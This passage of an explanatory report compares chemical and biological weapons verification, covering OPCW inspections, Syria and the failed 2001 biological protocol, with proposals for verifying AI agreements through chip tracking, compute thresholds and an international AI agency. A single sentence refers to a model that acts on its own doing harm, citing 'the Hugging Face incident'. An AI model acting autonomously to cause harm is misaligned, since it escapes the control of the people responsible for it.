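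Trade restrictions then gave companies a reason to want their governments to join. The convention barred members from trading Schedule 2 chemicals with non-members from April 2000. The main American trade association estimated that staying out could cost its member companies up to $600 million a year in exports, and it lobbied the Senate to ratify. The Senate ratified the convention in April 1997 by 74 votes to 26, five days before it took effect. The industry probably couldn't have won the vote alone, but its support made it hard for opponents to claim that inspection would ruin American business.

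Managed access dealt with much of the remaining worry about secrets. As in nuclear inspections, a site's owner can shield unrelated secrets, for example by removing papers or switching off computers. Inspectors can choose a few buildings at random instead of entering them all. They can also run a chemical analyser in a "blinded" mode, which compares a sample with a library of relevant chemicals and shows only the matches. This lets them check for nerve agent without learning the company's recipe. If the owner withholds something, the government must make every reasonable effort to answer the inspectors' question another way.

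### The inspection that nobody has requested

Inspectors make routine visits only to declared plants. For other sites, the convention lets a member that suspects another of a violation demand a short-notice visit, called a challenge inspection. Inspectors can then go anywhere in the accused country, including a military base, and the accused has no right to refuse.

1. A member names the site and explains its suspicion to the OPCW.
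2. The OPCW's Executive Council of 41 governments has 12 hours to stop the inspection, which takes a three-quarters majority, or 31 votes.
3. The accused government gets at least 12 hours' notice before the team lands.
4. The government takes the team to the edge of the site, where inspectors can watch vehicles leaving.
5. It must let them inside within 108 hours of their arrival in the country. They then have up to 84 hours to inspect, under managed access.

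A test-ban inspection would need a council's approval, but a chemical weapons inspection goes ahead unless a large majority objects. An accused country's allies therefore have a much harder time blocking a chemical weapons inspection.

Yet 23 years after the convention took effect, *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Greengarden, 2020) still called such a request "uncharted territory". No government seems to have announced one since, though members have had suspicions. In 2018 the American ambassador to the OPCW accused Iran of hiding a plant for filling aerial bombs, according to The Algemeiner's *US Ambassador* (2018), but he did so in a speech rather than in a request for an inspection.

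Governments have several likely reasons for this restraint. A government that names a site may reveal how it learned about it. If inspectors find nothing, perhaps because the owner used the 108 hours to clear up, the accused government can claim to be innocent. The accused government can also demand an inspection in return. Asking questions quietly through diplomats is less risky, and the convention provides for that too. The possibility of a challenge may deter some governments from cheating, but each year without a challenge makes requesting one look more hostile.

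### Syria: a declaration that inspectors did not believe

In August 2013, rockets filled with sarin killed roughly 1,400 people in Ghouta, outside Damascus. Syria joined the convention that autumn under pressure from Russia and the United States, to avoid American airstrikes (Arab News, *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria*, 2026). It declared 26 sites and about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. Foreign ships carried most of the chemicals out of Syria during the civil war, and by January 2016 contractors and governments had destroyed everything Syria had declared. That was a real gain, because whatever President Assad kept was almost certainly a small part of his stockpile.

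But Assad did keep some chemical weapons. OPCW staff soon found gaps in Syria's declaration, and from 2014 they told members every year that they couldn't confirm it was complete. Syrian forces also dropped chlorine, which isn't on any of the treaty's schedules because water companies and factories use huge amounts of it. Using it as a weapon is still illegal, but inspectors had no stock to count. Sarin attacks followed in 2017 at Khan Shaykhun and Ltamenah. As al-bab's *Syria escalates non-cooperation over chemical weapons* (2021) points out, Syria had either held back sarin in 2013 or started making it again.

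At first the OPCW could say only whether someone had used a chemical weapon. A joint team with the UN could name those responsible, and blamed the Syrian government for several attacks, but Russia vetoed the renewal of its mandate in late 2017. Britain and its allies then bypassed the Security Council by taking the question to the OPCW's members, who voted 82 to 24 at a special session on 27 June 2018 to let the organisation identify the perpetrators itself. In April 2020 its new team blamed Syria's air force for chemical attacks on Ltamenah. A year later members voted 87 to 15 to suspend Syria's voting rights, the first time they had done this to any member.

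al-bab's *Syria's non-compliance over chemical weapons causes a dilemma* (2020) argues that the convention has no real enforcement mechanism because its designers assumed that countries willing to join would comply. That is a little harsh, since members can refer a serious case to the Security Council. For Syria the referral was worth little while Russia had a veto. The 2018 vote solved the problem of who could assign blame but not the problem of what to do next.

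As with Syria's nuclear file, inspectors made progress only after Assad's fall. By January 2026 they had information about more than 100 possible sites besides the 26 declared, according to Global Issues' *Syria signals renewed cooperation on chemical weapons destruction* (2026). But the OPCW and the new government postponed a visit to one location in 2025 because nobody could guarantee the team's safety (OPCW, 2026). The HALO Trust, a mine-clearing charity, told the Security Council in March 2026 that unexploded bombs probably littered many of the storage sites, according to Rev's transcript, *UN Security Council Meeting on 3/10/26* (2026).

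The Associated Press (2026) reported that in May the inspectors found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets, some of the type used at Ghouta. By then the Syrian government had arranged 32 visits and handed over more than 60,000 pages of documents, according to UN News' *Syria*. Russia's delegate questioned how quickly the OPCW was assigning blame and said the organisation had "long ago compromised itself". France thought the discovery had only begun to reveal the hidden programme.

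By September, Syria had destroyed at least 42 aerial bombs, the first such destruction since 2014 (Al-Monitor, *Syria destroys 42 bombs in chemical stockpile purge*, 2026). On 24 November, the OPCW's director-general praised Syria's cooperation, according to the state news agency (Ibrahim, *OPCW commends Syria's cooperation in destroying chemical weapons from ousted regime*, 2026).

The finds show that the OPCW's staff were right to refuse for a decade to certify the declaration. They could tell from samples, interviews and contradictory documents that it was wrong, much as nuclear inspectors could in North Korea, but they couldn't find the weapons until a government wanted them to.

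### A biological ban without inspectors

Diplomats originally discussed chemical and biological weapons together. In 1968 Britain proposed dealing with biological weapons first, because a ban looked easier. Most armies considered germs too slow and unpredictable to be of much use, and in 1969 President Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme without waiting for a treaty. The Soviet Union rejected foreign inspectors, as it had since the Baruch Plan. Western governments thought they were giving up little and accepted a ban without inspectors. A treaty member that suspects a violation can complain to the Security Council, where the accused state or its ally may have a veto.

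The Soviet Union signed the convention but expanded its weapons programme. Around 1974 it set up Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian drug and vaccine organisation that employed tens of thousands of people and worked on weapons. In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. The United States suspected a leak from the plant but had no right to send inspectors. After the Soviet Union collapsed, a team led by the American biologist Matthew Meselson found that most of the victims had been in a narrow strip downwind of the plant on the day of the leak, a pattern that tainted meat could not explain.

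A senior Biopreparat scientist defected to Britain in 1989 and described the programme. American and British experts visited four of its sites in January 1991 and left convinced he was right, but their hosts had a civilian explanation for everything they saw. President Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed. Russia, Britain and the United States agreed to visit one another's laboratories, but the visits stopped within a few years, and no foreigner has inspected Russia's military biological laboratories.

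### The protocol that failed in 2001

These discoveries persuaded governments to try to add inspections to the convention. An expert group reported on possible measures in 1993, and the BWC Special Conference (1994) noted that the report left technical questions open, including which agents and what quantities to check. Negotiations on a legally binding protocol began the following year. The BWC Ad Hoc Group (1997) had a draft under which each member would send declarations to a new organisation, but even the word "verification" was still in square brackets, which mark disputed text. By 2001 the chairman had written a compromise of about 210 pages. It would have required declarations from biodefence laboratories and some vaccine plants, random visits to check those declarations, and investigations of suspected violations.

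In July 2001 the United States rejected the draft protocol, saying no redrafting would fix it. American officials argued that the protocol would not catch a determined cheat and that site visits would expose secrets about biological defence and commercial products. That December they proposed ending the negotiating group's mandate, and the talks stopped.

American drug companies had lobbied against random visits, partly because they feared for their trade secrets. A chemical company can often protect a process by hiding the temperature, the catalyst or the order of steps, but a biotechnology company's most valuable secret may be a strain of microbe, and a visitor who left with a few cells could grow more. A copied file of AI model weights creates a similar problem. The companies also feared that an inspector might find traces of a dangerous organism that were there for a harmless reason,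 and that the news would ruin them.

Growth also explains why there is so little to count. Under good conditions a bacterium may divide every half hour, so one cell has 48 doublings in a day:

2⁴⁸ ≈ 280 trillion cells

At a trillionth of a gram each, they would weigh about 280 grams, and a tank of about 100 litres could hold them. A nuclear inspector who finds that 8 kg of plutonium is missing has learned something important, but a biological inspector who finds every vial in place has learned very little, because a government could have started a weapons stock from a sample too small for its absence to be noticed. It could then destroy the stock, sterilise the tank and go back to making vaccine.

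This argument is strong but incomplete, as UN inspectors showed in Iraq. They couldn't count microbes, so they tracked growth medium, the nutrients used to culture them. Iraq had imported about 39 tonnes of it, far more than its hospitals needed, and could not account for about 17 tonnes. Faced with this evidence, Iraq admitted in July 1995 that it had produced biological agents. The inspectors had import records and very broad rights under the ceasefire terms, and a country that made its own growth medium would have been harder to catch. But a militarily useful stock requires large tanks, supplies, dryers and a way to spread the agent, all of which inspectors can look for.

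American motives were probably mixed as well. In September 2001 *The New York Times* revealed that the government had secretly built a small production plant and a model of a Soviet germ bomb to study the threat. Officials called the projects defensive, but declaring them to foreign inspectors would have been awkward.

### Where the talks stand in 2026

In 2022 members set up a working group on strengthening the convention. UNIDIR's *Verifying the BWC* notes that this brought verification back into formal talks for the first time in 20 years. The group works by consensus, so any government can block a result. It failed to adopt a report in December 2025, according to CBW Events' *Closure of WG7, some reflections* (2025), and met twice more in 2026.

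By the end of August, delegates had provisionally agreed on 93.5 per cent of the text. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) names Iran and Russia as the two countries that had raised objections in recent sessions, though the United States also questioned references to legally binding verification. Governments also still disagree about export controls. According to the same reports, some importing countries want to be able to challenge refusals to sell them biological equipment, while exporters insist on making those decisions themselves.

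The 2025 draft would create another working group rather than an inspectorate. The group would meet for about 20 days a year to consider declarations, visits, investigations and possibly a new organisation. In August delegates accepted a Dutch compromise on its agenda, which, according to a United Nations transcript, covers prohibited activities, agents and their quantities, and equipment. Experts left much the same questions open in 1993. The group would report to a conference due in 2032, 60 years after the convention opened for signature.

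Even that is uncertain. The current group has one session left, on 7–11 December 2026, according to UNODA's *Biological Weapons Convention Working Group on the Strengthening of the Convention*. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian diplomat who presided over the 2022 conference, warned in August that without agreement "the whole process risks imploding", according to CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026).

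### Technology or interests

The simplest explanation for why only the chemical treaty has inspectors is technical. Chemical weapons for a battlefield take tonnes of material, which requires plants, suppliers and storage, while microbes multiply, so a biological weapon can be grown from a small sample. Visitors to Biopreparat in 1991 saw the inside of a weapons programme and still couldn't prove it was one, so routine visits to ordinary vaccine plants would probably have proved even less.

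But technology doesn't explain the timing. In 1972 governments had no agreed way to inspect chemical plants either. They considered chemical weapons too useful to give up without inspections, so they kept negotiating for two more decades. They accepted a ban on biological weapons without inspections because they thought those weapons nearly useless. By the time the Soviet programme had shown that this was a mistake, the ban was already in force and no country had a declared stockpile to trade away.

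Toxins allow a useful comparison because both treaties cover them. Ricin, a poison from castor beans, is on Schedule 1 of the chemical convention, so a laboratory that makes enough of it must declare it to the OPCW. The biological convention provides for no inspections of the same laboratory. Ricin is easier to inspect for than anthrax because it can't reproduce, but it shows that the biological convention lacks inspection even where inspection is feasible.

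Company interests support the same conclusion. Chemical firms risked losing export markets if their governments stayed out, and they had years of trial inspections to learn what they could protect. Drug firms faced no similar threat to their exports and had more to lose from a single stolen sample. That fear was reasonable because microbes can multiply, so the two explanations overlap. Biology would have made any inspectorate weaker than the OPCW and lowered what governments could expect in return for their secrets, but they could still have built a modest one. The United States rejected the 2001 protocol because it judged the likely gain too small to outweigh the drawbacks, and other governments chose not to go ahead without it.

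## What an AI inspectorate could count

UN inspectors in Iraq couldn't count microbes, so they counted the growth medium used to grow them. Governments worry about what an AI model can do, but inspectors can't count an ability directly either. An AI inspectorate would need to count something physical that is hard to make in secret and closely linked to the danger.

Developing a frontier model takes algorithms, data, skilled people, electricity and chips. Algorithms and data fit on a few drives, and electricity has many other uses. For these reasons, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, propose accounting for the specialised chips that do the arithmetic. Their RAND working paper had not been peer reviewed, but most other verification studies also start with chips.

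### Chips compared with uranium

| | Nuclear material | AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| Concentration of supply | Many countries mine uranium, and a dozen or so enrich it | One company makes almost all the most advanced chips |
| Countability | Fuel assemblies are easy to count, but liquids and powders need measuring | Every chip is a separate item and can carry its own identity number |
| Detectability | Gives off radiation and leaves traces | Leaves no such trace, though large sites need a lot of power and cooling |
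| Useful life | Thousands of years or more | A few years |
| Civilian demand | Mainly power stations, research and medicine | Almost every industry |

The comparison between chips and nuclear material is strongest on supply. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) point out that TSMC of Taiwan makes almost all advanced processors, three companies make the fast memory they need, and only the Dutch company ASML builds the machines that print the finest circuits. Inspectors at a few factories could therefore register each new chip before it reached a customer. Lilienthal's group wanted to control uranium at the mine for much the same reason. The location of the main factories is diplomatically awkward because China claims Taiwan, which isn't a UN member, but the IAEA has long applied safeguards there under a special arrangement.

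Chips are also easier to count than plutonium dissolved in a tank, because a chip is either in its rack or not.

The short useful life of AI chips would also help inspectors. A chip from 2020 is slow and expensive to run compared with a new one, whereas plutonium from 1960 is still dangerous. If inspectors tracked every new chip, any stock that a government had hidden before the agreement would gradually lose its value.

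AI chips would be harder to monitor than nuclear material. A speck of enriched uranium can expose a secret plant years later, but a chip leaves no comparable trace when its owner moves it. An AI agency would also have to monitor a product that companies buy by the million for ordinary business.

Making a bomb uses up uranium, but a chip is unchanged by its work, an important difference that the table leaves out. The same chip can do a permitted job in the morning and a forbidden one in the afternoon, so a count of chips shows what their owner could do, but inspectors would need other evidence to learn what the owner has done.

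### How much computing is too much

IAEA inspectors use the significant quantity to judge how much missing material matters. AI policy has a rough equivalent in the compute threshold, an amount of training compute above which special rules apply. Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP is presumed to pose systemic risk, and its developer has extra duties. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies to report training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP, until President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

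Inspectors can convert a threshold into a number of chips:

chips = total operations ÷ (useful operations per chip per second × seconds)

Developers get roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second from an Nvidia H100, a chip announced in 2022. At that rate, one chip would do about 3.1 × 10²¹ operations in 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP would therefore need about 32,000 chips to finish in that time.

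The next table repeats the calculation for other thresholds at one kilowatt per chip, which matches Koopmanschap and Barten's figure of 10 megawatts (MW) for 10,000 H100s.

| Training compute (FLOP) | Chips needed for 90 days | Approximate power | Where the figure appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | 320 | 0.3 MW | The strictest ban in the proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten reviewed |
| 10²⁵ | 3,200 | 3 MW | The EU's AI Act and one proposed ban |
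| 10²⁶ | 32,000 | 32 MW | The American order of 2023 |
| 10²⁷ | 320,000 | 320 MW | Two proposed bans |

The thresholds in the proposed bans differ by a factor of 1,000. An agency would be looking for one of the largest industrial sites in a country at the top of that range, and a few rows of cabinets at the bottom. Newer chips do more work, so fewer would be needed today.

A compute threshold is also a weaker measure than a significant quantity. Physics determines that eight kilograms of plutonium can become a bomb, whereas training compute is only a guide to what a model might be able to do. Ansari (2026) notes in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that the training compute of frontier models has doubled about every six months, while the EU's threshold stays fixed until officials change it. Ansari adds that the EU, American and British systems have all relied on companies' own figures,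 with no independent technical way to check them.

### Checking a declared stock

Under an agreement, each government would declare its AI chips and where they are. Inspectors could check a random sample, as they do in a plutonium store. Suppose 1 per cent of a large declared stock is missing, and inspectors choose 300 entries at random from the list and ask to see those chips. The chance that all 300 are present is

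0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

so the inspectors have about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one gap. The size of the stock hardly matters, and 300 checks work about as well for ten million chips as for one million.

But 1 per cent of ten million is 100,000 chips, enough for three training runs of 10²⁶ FLOP at once. An agency would need to check about 930 chips to have the same 95 per cent chance of noticing the loss of just 32,000, or 0.32 per cent of the stock. That is still a modest job for a few teams, and far easier than finding 8 kg missing from a plant that processes tonnes of plutonium.

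The calculation assumes that inspectors can identify each chip and reach it before anyone brings in a substitute. A missing chip may have an innocent explanation, such as a repair or a clerical error, so one gap would lead to an inquiry but wouldn't prove a violation. Sampling a list also can't reveal chips that aren't on it.

### From counting chips to counting their work

Baker and colleagues divide the inspectors' job into four questions:

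1. Did the declared computing jobs happen as the owner described them?
2. Do the models, data and code in those jobs comply with the rules?
3. Did the declared chips do anything else?
4. Does anyone have a large number of undeclared chips?

A violator needs to get past only one of these checks, so the whole system is about as strong as its weakest part.

For the first question, inspectors could repeat part of the training. A developer would save copies of the model at intervals during training and record which data it used in between. Inspectors would pick a few intervals at random. For each one, they would start from the saved copy, repeat the training on computers that both sides trusted, and check whether the result was close to the next copy. Only a verdict would leave those computers, which would protect the developer's secrets. Researchers still have to work out how to make such records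 hard to forge.

Answering the third question would require accounts much like the IAEA's material balances, but in units of computing time. Inspectors would estimate how much work the chips did, perhaps from their power use, and subtract the declared jobs. If a company ran 100,000 chips for 90 days, a secret run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take up 32 per cent of their time and should be obvious. If it ran a million chips over the same period, the secret run would take up only 3.2 per cent, which meters and estimates with a 5 per cent margin of error could miss.

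Large plutonium plants have the same problem, and data centres are growing quickly. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* estimated that the leading sites of mid-2024 had the equivalent of 100,000 H100s and projected that Colossus 2, built by Elon Musk's company xAI, would reach 1.4 million in 2026. For the largest sites, an agency would need very accurate meters or would have to rely heavily on its other checks.

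Baker and colleagues propose six kinds of check, which they call layers. Each could in principle answer all four questions:

- security features inside the chips, which could produce signed records of their work
- taps on the cables between chips, to compare the traffic with the declared jobs
- sensors that measure power use or other physical signals
- programmes for whistleblowers
- interviews with staff
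- national intelligence

The first three need substantial research, and the paper describes how vulnerable chips are. Intel reported 55 weaknesses in its own and AMD's security technologies for 2024. Fixing a flaw in a chip's design can mean replacing the chip, and replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Separate taps and sensors avoid some of this expense because technicians could add them to existing machines, but the most thorough taps would require redesigning the equipment around the chips.

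The last three layers depend on people and could start much sooner. Google listed 1,254 contributors to its Gemini models, and Meta listed 529 for Llama 3. It would be hard to keep that many people quiet about a serious violation. But a government could give the work to a small, loyal team, and as AI takes over more of the programming, fewer people will need to know. Nobody knows how likely a whistleblower would be to come forward, so it is difficult to rely on whistleblowing alone.

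### What inspectors could use today

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) estimate that most of the methods they catalogue need years of research. Physical inspection is the main exception. Inspectors could visit data centres now, count the chips and install cameras to check that none leave. Scher and Thiergart argue more broadly that access for inspectors can often replace technology. A government that won't wait for secure chips can let more inspectors in, if it will accept the intrusion.

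Ansari rates 20 hardware-related methods by how close they are to use. The table below combines his ratings with the assessments by Baker and colleagues.

| Readiness | Methods |
|---|---|
| Usable now | Visits to data centres, cloud companies' billing records, customs data, whistleblower programmes and interviews |
| Needs engineering | A worldwide chip registry, and software that checks a chip's location |
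| Needs research or new hardware | Meters inside chips, secure records of training, sealed tamper-proof enclosures and remote off-switches |
| Speculative | A system that starts a large training run only after several governments approve it electronically |

The location check, for example, is nearly ready. A trusted computer sends a chip a coded question and times the answer. No signal travels faster than light, which covers 300 km in a millisecond, so a chip that answers within two milliseconds can be no more than 300 km away. Several dozen such computers could cover the world, and Ansari's sources put the cost below $1 million over several years. The answer can be trusted only if nobody has extracted the secret key that identifies the chip.

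Ansari's main finding is that the methods a treaty would need most are among the least developed. Chipmakers might need 18 months to four years to develop a secure meter, and it might take another four years for enough customers to install the new chips. A project started today would therefore take at least five and a half years. By then chip production may be less concentrated, which would make it harder to ensure that every new chip had a meter.

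Software has identified AI training with 95 per cent accuracy from signs such as power use and network traffic, but nobody has systematically tested it against an operator trying to fool it. An international inspectorate would have to assume that some operators would try to do so.

Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, goes through 24 of the nuclear agency's tools and looks for an AI equivalent of each. She discusses three in detail:

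- The IAEA has a database that automatically collects news, scientific papers and company announcements twice a day for its analysts to sort. She rates an AI version as highly feasible, since independent researchers could build one without anyone's permission.
- Countries can voluntarily give the IAEA information beyond what their agreements require. AI companies could similarly publish more about accidents, outside audits and attempts to break their models' safeguards. She gives this a medium rating because it depends on their goodwill.
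- Nuclear plants must submit a complete list of their material. She rates an equivalent list of hardware in data centres as low.

The low rating reflects political rather than technical difficulty. Companies already know what hardware they own, but no international body can make them report it. Tools that collect public information therefore rate highest in the comparison, and the tool most like safeguards rates lowest. An agency could start with the easy tools, but without declarations and inspections to check the results against, it would depend on what companies chose to reveal.

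*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) sorts ten methods by whose cooperation they need. Governments can use satellites, customs records and financial intelligence without the suspect's consent. Inspections require access, and automatic reports from chips require an agreement about how companies make the chips. Sorting methods this way helps in judging their prospects, because North Korea and Iran both stopped cooperating when inspections became uncomfortable.

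### What satellites can show about a data centre

A large data centre is easy to spot from space because it gives off so much heat. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, a site with 10,000 H100s emits about 10 MW of heat but fits in a building of roughly 2,000 square metres, typically with cooling towers or large chillers beside it. In the United States, 43 per cent of commercial buildings above about 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3 per cent of smaller ones, so a small building with a large array of towers stands out.

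In one test, an image-recognition program found every data centre above 10 MW and missed all four below. Smaller sites have fewer distinguishing features. At around 1 MW, for example, the cooling equipment looks like that of a hospital or hotel. Four misses are a tiny sample, and intelligence agencies may do better, but this explanation for the limit is convincing.

Commercial satellites now photograph sites often enough for analysts to follow construction closely. One company, Vantor, can photograph a priority site 15 times a day, according to Scientific American's *War is getting harder to hide from space*. Images can also reveal errors in what companies announce. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compared images of two sites, in the United Arab Emirates and in Memphis, with public claims about them and found inconsistencies.

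Sharper satellite images won't show how many chips a data centre contains. Analysts at Epoch AI, a research group that maps AI data centres, estimate a site's power from the number and size of its cooling fans. TechSpot reports that the estimate can be wrong by a factor of two, depending on how fast the fans turn. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* describes how the analysts used the state of the turbines outside one site, along with Musk's social media posts, to judge that 110,000 chips were operating there. An inspectorate could hardly accuse a government on such evidence.

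A thermal image in *Satellites reveal heat leaking from largest US cryptocurrency mining center* shows which parts of a huge computing site are running, but not what the chips are doing. The site mines cryptocurrency, and the heat from AI training might look much the same. Baker and colleagues therefore treat satellite images as a supplement to their six layers. An AI agency would mainly use satellites to decide where to send inspectors.

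### The chips that nobody has located

Koopmanschap and Barten reviewed eight sets of proposals for verifying AI agreements. They divided the task into stopping misuse at monitored sites, keeping new chips from escaping the system, and finding chips that are already outside it. Most of the proposals focus more on monitored sites than on hidden ones. For example, seven of the eight include on-site inspectors, but only one includes geophysical sensing, which picks up signals such as vibrations.

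Epoch AI estimates that the world has 20.2 million advanced AI chips. It has traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. Of the other 4.5 million, it attributes about 1.1 million to China in general and the rest to a mixture of smaller and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of these, leaving perhaps a million untraced. A million chips would be enough for about 30 training runs of 10²⁶ FLOP at once, though there is no sign that anyone has gathered them in one place.

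An inspectorate could also know who owns the chips without knowing where they are. Epoch's map of data centres covered only about 15 per cent of the chips, or 3 million. Its researchers were looking for the largest sites and had no right to demand records, so an official agency should do much better. But it would probably start with a declaration it couldn't fully check, as the IAEA did in North Korea.

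Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that finding hidden chips is the part of the system most likely to fail. They couldn't rule out that a government actively concealing a site could hide the equivalent of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s there. They expect the other two tasks to be manageable, since inspectors could shut down a suspicious data centre, and governments could halt chip production as a last resort. Their judgement covers only engineering and leaves out law, commerce, sovereignty and how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement. Those were often the first things to go wrong in the nuclear cases.

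### Where counting chips stops working

Training a model to a particular level of ability takes less computing as researchers improve their methods. If the amount needed halves every year, a run that takes 32,000 chips today would take 8,000 in two years, fewer than satellites can reliably find, and 1,000 in five. Better chips would reduce the number further. An agency could keep lowering its threshold, but it would then have to inspect universities and ordinary businesses as well as a few giant data centres.

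Baker and colleagues think that limiting computing probably cannot keep a given ability out of reach indefinitely. They see verification as a way to watch the most advanced models, so that governments can understand new dangers and prepare defences before the abilities spread. That aim is more modest than the IAEA's, and more realistic. Limits on chip production or on costly research could give governments more time, but they would also hold back harmless work.

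Developers can also spread one training run over several sites. According to Ansari, start-ups have trained models of up to 10 billion weights across continents over ordinary internet connections. These models are small compared with frontier models, but the technique is improving. Scher and Thiergart conclude that inspectors may have to watch even fairly small data centres. They prefer to track chips, because a chip remains the same object wherever its owner puts it.

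Copied models are a more basic problem. An agency could know the location of every chip in the world and still miss a few copies of a stolen model. Scher and Thiergart suggest keeping a dangerous model's weights inside heavily guarded data centres and monitoring all use of the model there. This might work for a new model whose owner wants to keep it secret, but it can't help with models whose weights companies have already published.

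Compute thresholds also miss much of the work done after a model's original training. A developer can train an existing model further or use a large model's answers to teach a smaller one. Letting a model compute for longer before it answers may also improve the result without any new training. Ansari lists all three as ways for a model to become more capable than expected from its training compute. One of the eight proposals in Koopmanschap and Barten's review sets a separate limit of 10²³ FLOP for later training, but that limit wouldn't cover the compute used to produce each answer.

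One of Scher and Thiergart's favoured ideas has the same gap. They would connect chips in groups of, say, 128, with fast links inside each group and slow links to the outside. The slow links could carry text to and from users but not the huge volume of data that chips exchange during a large training run. This could work with small changes to existing equipment and without inspectors reading anyone's code. But the plan relies on answering questions being safe, and a model that acts on its own can do harm without further training, as the Hugging Face incident showed.

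Some harm depends entirely on what people ask a model to do. The same model might help one biologist design a vaccine and another design a pathogen, using the same chips for about the same time. Chemical inspectors can take a sample and check it for nerve agent. The nearest equivalent for AI would be to test the model for dangerous abilities. The UK's AI Security Institute has run a pilot with the AI developer Anthropic and the software group OpenMined in which secure chips kept both the tests and the model confidential. Scher and Thiergart warn that the science of such tests is at an early stage, so even an honestly run test of the right model could miss something important.

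### The dispute about clear lines

Elisabeth Röhrlich, a historian of the IAEA at the University of Vienna, argues in *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory* that most nuclear proliferation crises were about where the line lay between peaceful and dangerous uses. The limits came out of political, legal and technical negotiations, and governments adopted the instruments they could agree on rather than the most reliable ones. Some critics say that AI has no such line, and Röhrlich disputes their premise that nuclear inspection works because its line is clear.

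The nuclear record supports her. Governments would have had no safeguards if they had waited for a line that nobody disputed. They negotiated Iran's 2015 enrichment limit, and the boundary for highly enriched uranium is a convention. India called its 1974 explosion peaceful.

Her reply is a good answer to the objection that AI can't be inspected because its limits would be arbitrary. But nuclear negotiators had some fixed points to bargain around. Nobody can make a practical bomb from uranium enriched to 4 per cent, and no discovery since 1945 has changed that. AI has no comparable fixed point, because a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP may one day do what now takes 10²⁶. Governments could still negotiate a limit for AI, but they would have to keep changing it. The EU's AI Act lets officials update its threshold but has no formula for doing so. States took about a year to write the model safeguards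 agreement of 1971, and at the pace Ansari reports, the computing used for frontier models would have quadrupled in that time.

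## Proposals for an international AI agency, and who supports them

If limits on AI have to change every few years, some organisation has to decide when to change them and check that countries comply. There are at least five kinds of proposal for such a body, most of them modelled on an existing organisation. The table lists them roughly in order of how much power governments would give up.

| Type of body | Model | Main power |
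|---|---|---|
| Scientific panel | The UN's climate panel | Publishing assessments of the evidence |
| Certifier of national regulators | Civil aviation | Withholding a certificate that countries need for trade |
| Inspectorate | The IAEA | Checking companies and data centres |
| Jointly owned project | Intelsat, an international satellite organisation | Building the most advanced AI itself |
| Treaty body that restricts development | Arms control treaties | Policing a ban on some training and research |

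### A panel that assesses the evidence

The UN already has an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, whose 40 members were appointed by the General Assembly in February 2026. The usual model for such a body is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, whose scientists review published research for governments. The AI panel released a preliminary report in July, at the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva. Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues (2026), in *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI*, highlight the report's evidence of human rights violations, harm to women and children, and weakened democratic institutions. In September the panel published a brief on the risk of losing control of AI, according to WAM's *Guterres welcomes global call to control frontier AI models* (2026).

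The panel's main weakness is that it can't demand evidence. When the September brief came out, Guterres could only encourage experts from the leading AI companies to engage with the panel. Those companies know the most about their own models, so a panel that relies on published research and the companies' goodwill may learn about a danger late.

Like the AI panel, the seismologists who prepared the test-ban network had no power over governments, but they designed and tested a working system. The panel has mainly written reports so far, but governments could give it similar practical work, such as comparing ways to test models.

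### Certifying countries instead of companies

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization that would judge how well each country regulates its own AI industry. In civil aviation, an international body similarly sets safety standards and audits national regulators, which inspect the airlines. The proposal also borrows from shipping and from the Financial Action Task Force, which assesses countries' rules against money laundering.

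Countries would need the organisation's certificate to trade freely. Certified countries would ban imports of goods made with AI from uncertified ones, and could refuse to sell those countries advanced chips. For example, if a carmaker in an uncertified country designed its engines with a locally built AI system, certified countries could turn away its cars.

The organisation could require each country to write these bans into its own law before getting a certificate. Enforcement would then be automatic, and governments would have to act together to stop it. This resembles the snapback provision in the 2015 Iran deal, which restored sanctions unless the Security Council voted otherwise.

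The organisation's board would include countries with and without leading AI companies, technical experts and civil society groups. National regulators would deal with AI companies directly, so foreign inspectors would have fewer chances to learn the companies' secrets. Countries that couldn't afford a capable regulator could ask the organisation to monitor companies for them.

This arrangement depends heavily on honest national regulators. A government that wants its companies to lead in AI could pass strict laws and enforce them loosely, and outside auditors might not notice. The trade bans would also be hard to apply to the United States and China, the countries that matter most, because AI is becoming part of almost everything they sell and few governments could do without imports from either. The plan also leaves out military AI, where Trager and colleagues expected progress to be slower.

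They thought governments could agree on the organisation's structure within six months of a global summit. Governments have held several AI summits since then but have not agreed on a structure.

### An inspectorate built in phases

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, follows the nuclear model most closely. His International AI Agency would both promote the benefits of AI and check its safety, much as the IAEA does for nuclear energy. It would grow in five phases:

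1. National AI safety institutes test the newest models.
2. The institutes share data and methods, and test some models together.
3. Governments turn the best methods into common standards at AI summits, perhaps with a permanent secretariat.
4. Staff compare what companies promised with what they did, and try out remote monitoring of chips.
5. Inspectors visit the largest data centres to check that nobody has tampered with the monitoring equipment.

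Belfield puts inspections last because he expects them to be contentious. He points out that the IAEA was about 13 years old when it adopted its model agreement on comprehensive inspections.

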